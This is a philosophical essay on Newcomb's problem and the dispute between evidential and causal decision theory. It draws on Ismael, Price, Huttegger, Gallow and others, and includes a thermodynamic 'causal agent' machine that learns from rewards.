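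This argument is persuasive about doughnuts, where the link depends on habit, which deliberation overrides. It is less persuasive about Newcomb's problem, which Price doesn't discuss here. The predictor is supposed to foresee how you will deliberate, so deliberating may not break the link between your choice and the prediction.

In her August 2025 reply, Ismael grants that the angels are not agents in Price's sense. She uses "agent" in a thinner sense that covers even rocks, since some of what happens is what rocks do. To deliberate, an agent in this sense also needs actions that are connected to the wider world, which the angels lack, and an inner organization for exploiting those connections, which rocks lack.

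Price also thinks that by "the future" we mean the direction in which we deliberate. Ismael takes no position on this and isn't sure what difference it makes. She objects more to his method of imagining an agent with its own direction in time and placing it in a world that runs the other way. Real agents evolved to use the records that the entropy gradient makes possible, so she thinks physics explains our direction in time and not the reverse. On reflection, she does find Price's approach useful because it discourages people from reading the agent's direction into the world itself and leaves room for theories in which influence runs backwards at the quantum level.

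Ismael says more about the past in her reply to another commentator, Zijian Zhu. A detective who suspects the husband on Monday and the butler on Tuesday is changing her mind about something already settled. A patient who changes his mind all night about an operation is different, because whether he has it depends on what he finally decides. Ismael explains the difference by repeating the claim from her 2023 paper that records screen the past off from present choices. She adds that this holds whether or not the chooser has seen the records.

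I doubt that this fully answers Price. If the woman with the doughnut has forgotten where she grew up and can't consult the records of her childhood, her choice could still be evidence for her about what they contain, unless something like Price's argument shows otherwise. Someone facing an opaque box is in the same position. Causal decision theory (CDT) tells you to hold the contents fixed even though you don't know them, and evidential decision theory (EDT) does not.

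### A machine that acts and learns

In *Physical Grounds for Causal Perspectivalism*, the physicist Gerard Milburn and the philosophers Sally Shrapnel and Peter Evans try to ground the agent's direction in thermodynamics. Their "causal agent" is a machine with sensors, actuators (parts that act on its surroundings), and a learning system that uses records of both. A supply of low-entropy energy keeps the machine from settling into equilibrium with its surroundings. The world does work on the sensors, while the actuators do work on the world, so finding something out and doing something are physically different processes for the machine.

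In a 2020 version of *Physical Grounds for Causal Perspectivalism*, Milburn and Shrapnel describe a machine that fires particles at a hill. Slow particles roll back to the machine, and fast ones go over the top and never return. At first it fires both kinds equally often. It records which kind it fired and whether the particle came back, and it gets a reward for each return. After a while it fires mostly slow particles, because it has learned that firing a slow one is a way to get a particle back.

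An outside observer who can't see the records would notice only that the machine was now sending less heat over the hill. Milburn and Shrapnel say that this outside description does not include causal relations, which are relations among the machine's records. Two machines of the same design will almost certainly have different records.

The example supports Ismael's claim that an agent's direction in time has a physical basis. It also gives Price some of what he asked for, since this machine, unlike the angels, acts on the world and adjusts its actions to get results. But Milburn and Shrapnel build in the difference between sensors and actuators, and they don't claim that the machine deliberates as a person does. They leave open whether human agents have something that it lacks. The machine's learning doesn't make it unpredictable, either. Anyone who could read its internal settings could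 predict which kind of particle it was likely to fire next, as long as they didn't feed the prediction back into it.

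## Does Ismael's view of causation favour taking one box or two?

If Ramsey is right that your present act gives you no evidence about the past while you deliberate, EDT and CDT should agree about Newcomb's problem. The only reason EDT favours taking one box is that doing so is evidence that the opaque box is full.

If a deliberator treats her act A as probabilistically independent of everything except its effects, and K, the state of the box, is not one of them, then P(K | A) = P(K). The two theories' formulas differ only over which of these probabilities to use, so they now give each act the same value. If she thinks there is a 50% chance that the box is full, the sums under either theory are:

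One box: 0.5 × $1,000,000 + 0.5 × $0 = $500,000

Two boxes: 0.5 × $1,001,000 + 0.5 × $1,000 = $501,000

On this assumption, followers of EDT should take both boxes too.

### Freedom over the act and freedom over the link

The weak point is the independence. Ismael's account of deliberation gives some support to the idea that you can assign your own act any probability you like. But EDT doesn't use that probability. It uses the probability that the box is full given the act, and you can change the first while leaving the second alone. With a predictor who is right 99% of the time, the figures are:

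| Your probability of taking one box | Probability that the box is full | EDT: one box / two boxes | CDT: one box / two boxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10.8% | $990,000 / $11,000 | $108,000 / $109,000 |
| 50% | 50% | $990,000 / $11,000 | $500,000 / $501,000 |
| 90% | 89.2% | $990,000 / $11,000 | $892,000 / $893,000 |

However she changes her mind, EDT favours one box and CDT favours two.

The river example that Ismael and Price used against Joyce supports the same conclusion. A woman on the bank is free to jump, but that doesn't let her revise the link between jumping and getting wet. A deliberator who knows the predictor's record can say much the same about the 99% link between her choice and the contents of the box. She learned of that link from the record, and being free to choose gives her no reason to discard it. Ismael and Price would let her keep it only if her choice caused the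 contents of the box, which is the point in dispute.

Ismael says that once you have made your decision, earlier evidence adds nothing to a prediction of your act. This makes your decision better evidence of what you will do than your past is, but it can still be evidence about your past.

Richard Jeffrey, who developed EDT, came to doubt that Newcomb problems are decisions. He thought people facing them know so much about how their acts correlate with the state of the world that they can't regard themselves as choosing freely. Joyce replied in 2007 that a deliberator's beliefs about her available acts are closely tied to the immediate causes of those acts, so her decision can give her evidence that outweighs anything she knew beforehand. Someone with a long history of taking both boxes can decide to take one, and that decision is better evidence of what she will do than her history. Joyce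 concluded that Newcomb problems are real decisions and counterexamples to EDT.

This seems a good answer to Jeffrey, but it concerns her evidence about the act and leaves open what she can infer about the box from the act. There is also a wider dispute over whether a deliberator can assign a probability to her own act. Liu and Price (2019), in *Ramsey and Joyce on Deliberation and Prediction*, think this dispute is often about how to use words such as "intention", "prediction" and "belief". Settling it would also leave the question about the box open, since the 99% link would remain.

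### Can thinking it over remove the link?

Eells's defence of EDT offers a reason why the link might disappear, if deliberation gives you the self-knowledge that his argument requires.

EDT would favour taking two boxes only if the link between the choice and the opaque box's contents became very weak. With the usual payoffs, the probability that the box is full would have to be less than 0.001 higher given one-boxing than given two-boxing. At the start the gap is 0.98.

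Brian Skyrms found in 1982 that deliberation might never get that far. He imagined a deliberator who keeps recalculating and becomes more confident of whichever act currently looks better. Following Eells and Jeffrey, he assumed that the gap closes as she becomes certain of what she will do. From many starting points, she first moves towards taking one box. As she nears certainty, the gap shrinks to 0.001, where the two acts have equal value, so she stops there, almost but not quite sure that she'll take one box.

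Huttegger (2023), in *Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*, changes the second assumption. In his model, the two conditional probabilities move towards each other as the deliberator learns about her own attitudes, whether or not she is close to certain about her act, and they stay equal once they meet. She may still lean towards one box at first. But the gap between the probabilities keeps closing after the acts reach equal value, so she starts to favour taking both boxes and ends up certain that she will. Huttegger lets her keep deliberating because, while her act and the contents are still correlated, she may have more to learn by thinking.

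The result depends on the gap closing, and Huttegger accepts that it won't always close. It should close for someone who acts "with integrity", meaning that her choice depends only on her beliefs, her desires and a decision rule she endorses. If she thinks the predictor knows something about how she decides that she can't discover by reflection, the correlation can survive, and EDT may still favour one box. A gap of a tenth of a percentage point is enough, so a predictor with even a slight advantage over her self-knowledge could leave the two theories recommending different choices. Huttegger's claim is more modest than Ramsey's claim that the act is irrelevant to the past for every deliberator, but he has a worked-out account of how the irrelevance could come about.

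### "Try it and see"

Counting the link as causal would also reconcile the theories, in favour of one box. Ismael and Price end their talk close to this position. They challenge people who think causation is wholly a feature of the world to produce a case in which "try it and see" reveals a correlation that would clearly be irrational to act on.

On Ismael and Price's approach, a correlation counts as causal if and only if it survives this kind of testing. A smoker who tries mints will find that they don't change her risk of cancer. But suppose someone plays Newcomb's game a hundred times, varying her choice, and finds the million nearly every time she takes one box and almost never when she takes two. By this standard, the contents of the box are an effect of her choice, and CDT favours one-boxing as well. Ismael and Price are prepared to accept strange results like this, including causes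 that work backwards in time. The slides present this as a challenge, though, and don't include a separate verdict from Ismael on how many boxes to take.

A causalist will reply that the box is already full or empty when she chooses, and that an intervention on her act would not change its contents. Her hundred trials are not interventions, because the predictor foresaw each of them, so they are no better evidence of causation than the barometer experiment.

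She could improve the experiment by letting a coin decide how many boxes she takes. If the predictor works by reading brains, the correlation should vanish, as the causalist expects. If it persisted, the causalist's view would be much harder to defend, because randomized trials are among the best evidence of causation. The causalist would have to suppose that some hidden factor affected both the coin and the prediction, or accept that the choice influenced the past.

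### A free bet with inside information

Price (2011), in *Causation, Chance and the Rational Significance of Supernatural Evidence*, gives the fullest argument for counting such links as causal. In his opening example, God offers you a free bet on a fair coin. A winning bet pays $100 on heads and $50 on tails. Satan, who is also truthful, then tells you that when you bet, the coin lands tails about 99% of the time.

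| | Expected winnings from the coin's 50% chance | Expected winnings from Satan's 99% |
|---|---|---|
| Bet on heads | $50 | $1 |
| Bet on tails | $25 | $49.50 |

It seems obvious that you should bet on tails, and Lewis's own views support this. He held that your confidence in an outcome should match its known chance unless you have something like a crystal ball, in which case he thought sticking to the chance was an "obvious blunder".

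Price now adds the option of not betting, which makes Satan's figure a probability conditional on your act. Lewis's version of CDT excludes such probabilities. Price argues that this leaves only the coin's 50% chance, which favours heads. So Lewis must give up his view about crystal balls, give up his version of CDT, or accept that being able to refuse free money changes which bet is better.

A causalist may be able to escape from this version. If you expect to bet, Satan's information already lowers your unconditional probability of heads. Let b be the probability that you bet:

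P(heads) = 0.01b + 0.5(1 − b)

Tails then has the higher value under CDT whenever b is above about 34%, and few people would turn down a free bet. Price could answer that a deliberator assigns no probability to her own act, and he defends this view later in the paper.

That escape doesn't work in Price's version of Newcomb's problem, in which a fair coin tossed at midnight will determine whether the opaque box contains the million (tails) or nothing (heads). Satan reports that the coin lands tails for 99% of people who take one box and heads for 99% of those who take two. These figures are exactly those of the original problem, and CDT favours two boxes whatever b is.

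Price concedes that a causalist has an argument here that she didn't have before. A one-boxer who wins the million would apparently have won $1,000 more by taking both boxes, whereas someone who bets on tails and wins would have won nothing by betting on heads. Price denies that the one-boxer would have won more. He proposes that B depends causally on A if an expert adviser would treat A as evidence for B when advising someone who is deciding whether to do A. By that definition, the toss depends on your choice, and if you had taken both boxes, the coin would probably have landed heads.

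In his view, you don't have to use "cause" in this way. You could keep the ordinary meaning and allow exceptions to CDT, as Lewis did for crystal balls. Either way, he thinks you should take one box. He compares two-boxers to a gambler who keeps betting on heads, keeps losing, and insists that the winners are irrational.

Suppose a gene causes both smoking and cancer, so that giving up cigarettes is evidence that you lack the gene. The definition then seems to imply, absurdly, that you could get rid of the gene by giving up cigarettes. Price answers with the coin test. People picked at random to stop smoking would carry the gene as often as anyone else, and he thinks a deliberator should regard her own choice in the same way. His reason comes partly from a 2007 paper by Ismael on self-confirming beliefs about one's own present act. He argues that if no earlier fact you could know about constrains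 your choice, your choice can't be evidence of such a fact for you.

This test limits Price's support for one-boxing. He favours taking one box when the predictor is a kind of seer who would foresee even a choice made by tossing a coin. He expects more realistic predictors to fail to foresee such a choice, and with them he favours taking two boxes. The predictor who studied you yesterday is probably of this second kind.

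A follower of EDT will want to know why she should set aside the predictor's 99% record, which comes from people who deliberated rather than tossed coins. Price replies that she could break any correlation between her act and a fact she already knew by doing the opposite of what the fact indicated. But she can't do that with the contents of a box she isn't allowed to open. If she couldn't learn the contents before choosing, even in principle, Price would say that the correlation would remain and is therefore causal.

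### The sticker on the present

In *Decision and foreknowledge*, Gallow argues that news from the future raises no new problem for CDT. He imagines two presents from Santa, one for you and one for your sister. One contains a toy and the other a lump of coal. You can put a decorative sticker on either present, and an oracle who can see the future tells you that the present with the sticker will turn out to hold the toy.

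Before the oracle spoke, four combinations of sticker and toy were equally likely. Two remain, and in both the sticker is on the present that holds the toy. EDT therefore favours putting the sticker on your own present. For CDT it makes no difference, because a sticker can't change what Santa wrapped. Gallow thinks the temptation to use your own present comes from confusing control over what you believe with control over what is true. If your sister paid $90 to put the sticker on her present, and you could see inside both, you would think she was wasting her money whichever one held the toy.

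Gallow also has an answer to the simpler betting cases. Suppose an oracle says that a fair coin will land tails, and someone offers you a $50 ticket that pays $150 on heads. If you work out what would happen from the coin's chances, you should buy the ticket for an expected gain of $25, which is terrible advice when you know you'll lose. Gallow thinks the mistake is using the chances. Your bet doesn't affect the coin, so you should hold the result fixed as tails. Buying the ticket then costs you $50, and CDT rightly favours refusing it.

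This responds well to the charge that causalists must ignore a crystal ball, but it does less to settle whether to take one box. The sister's present is much like the opaque box, and the relative who can see inside it is like the friend who had looked into the box. Price would deny that the toy would have stayed where it was if the sticker had gone elsewhere, so neither side has a reason to change its view. But Gallow aimed only to show that these cases leave the old dispute unchanged, and he seems to succeed.

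The sticker case causes more trouble for attempts to end the dispute by treating choices as interventions. Christopher Meek and Clark Glymour suggested in 1994 that EDT and CDT disagree about the nature of choice, not about what is rational. They argued that both theories can give the same advice once we regard a choice as an intervention from outside the usual causal order. Gallow points out that the theories still give different advice in the sticker case, because the oracle's news connects where you put the sticker with what Santa did, even if your will is completely free of the past. So EDT and CDT would not agree in every case even if every deliberator had Ramsey's contingency.

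### What fills the Causal Role for someone facing the boxes?

Ismael's 2016 paper bears on what it would mean to call the link between the choice and the box's contents causal. She doesn't apply her idea of the Causal Role to Newcomb's problem, so the rest of this argument is an inference from her view.

In ordinary life, the relations we should rely on when choosing means to our ends are also the ones that interventions reveal. Giving up smoking is a sensible way to lower the risk of cancer, and an intervention would show that it lowers the risk. Neither is true of eating mints. Newcomb's problem may separate these two parts of the causal role. One-boxers rely on the link between taking one box and finding a million in it, although an intervention on the choice would leave the contents unchanged. Price doesn't use Ismael's term "role", but he similarly thinks the puzzle is hard because two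 normal criteria for causation conflict.

Suppose that "cause" refers rigidly to whatever fills the Causal Role for us in ordinary cases. Those relations run from earlier to later and show up under intervention, so yesterday's prediction is not an effect of today's choice. Two-boxers are then right about causation, but it doesn't follow that they are right about what to do. A thirsty visitor to Twin Earth might still want to drink XYZ even though it isn't water. Likewise, a one-boxer can admit that the link between choice and prediction isn't causal and use it anyway. The philosopher Michael Dummett took a position of this kind in 1954. Price reports that Dummett called the relation that would let someone act for the sake of the past "quasi-causation", and thought it could support reasoning from means to ends.

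On the other reading, "cause" applies to whatever fills the role for the agent in question, and one-boxers can call the link causal. But the link fills that role only if people facing the boxes ought to choose by it, and two-boxers deny that they should. So neither reading of the word settles how many boxes to take.

Ismael's 2023 account of records gives two-boxers firmer support. When she asks what a choice could change, she holds fixed the present large-scale state of the world, which includes the money, so there is reason to think your choice doesn't influence what is in the boxes. A one-boxer can accept this and still ask why, when she can't see into the box, she should ignore the evidence her choice gives her about its contents. Price similarly argues that defenders of any theory of causation must explain why knowing about causes should guide someone making a decision. Ismael has an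 explanation for ordinary cases, since she thinks we have causal concepts because they help us act. That explanation is harder to apply to Newcomb's problem, where, given the predictor's record, the people who ignored the causal facts got the million.
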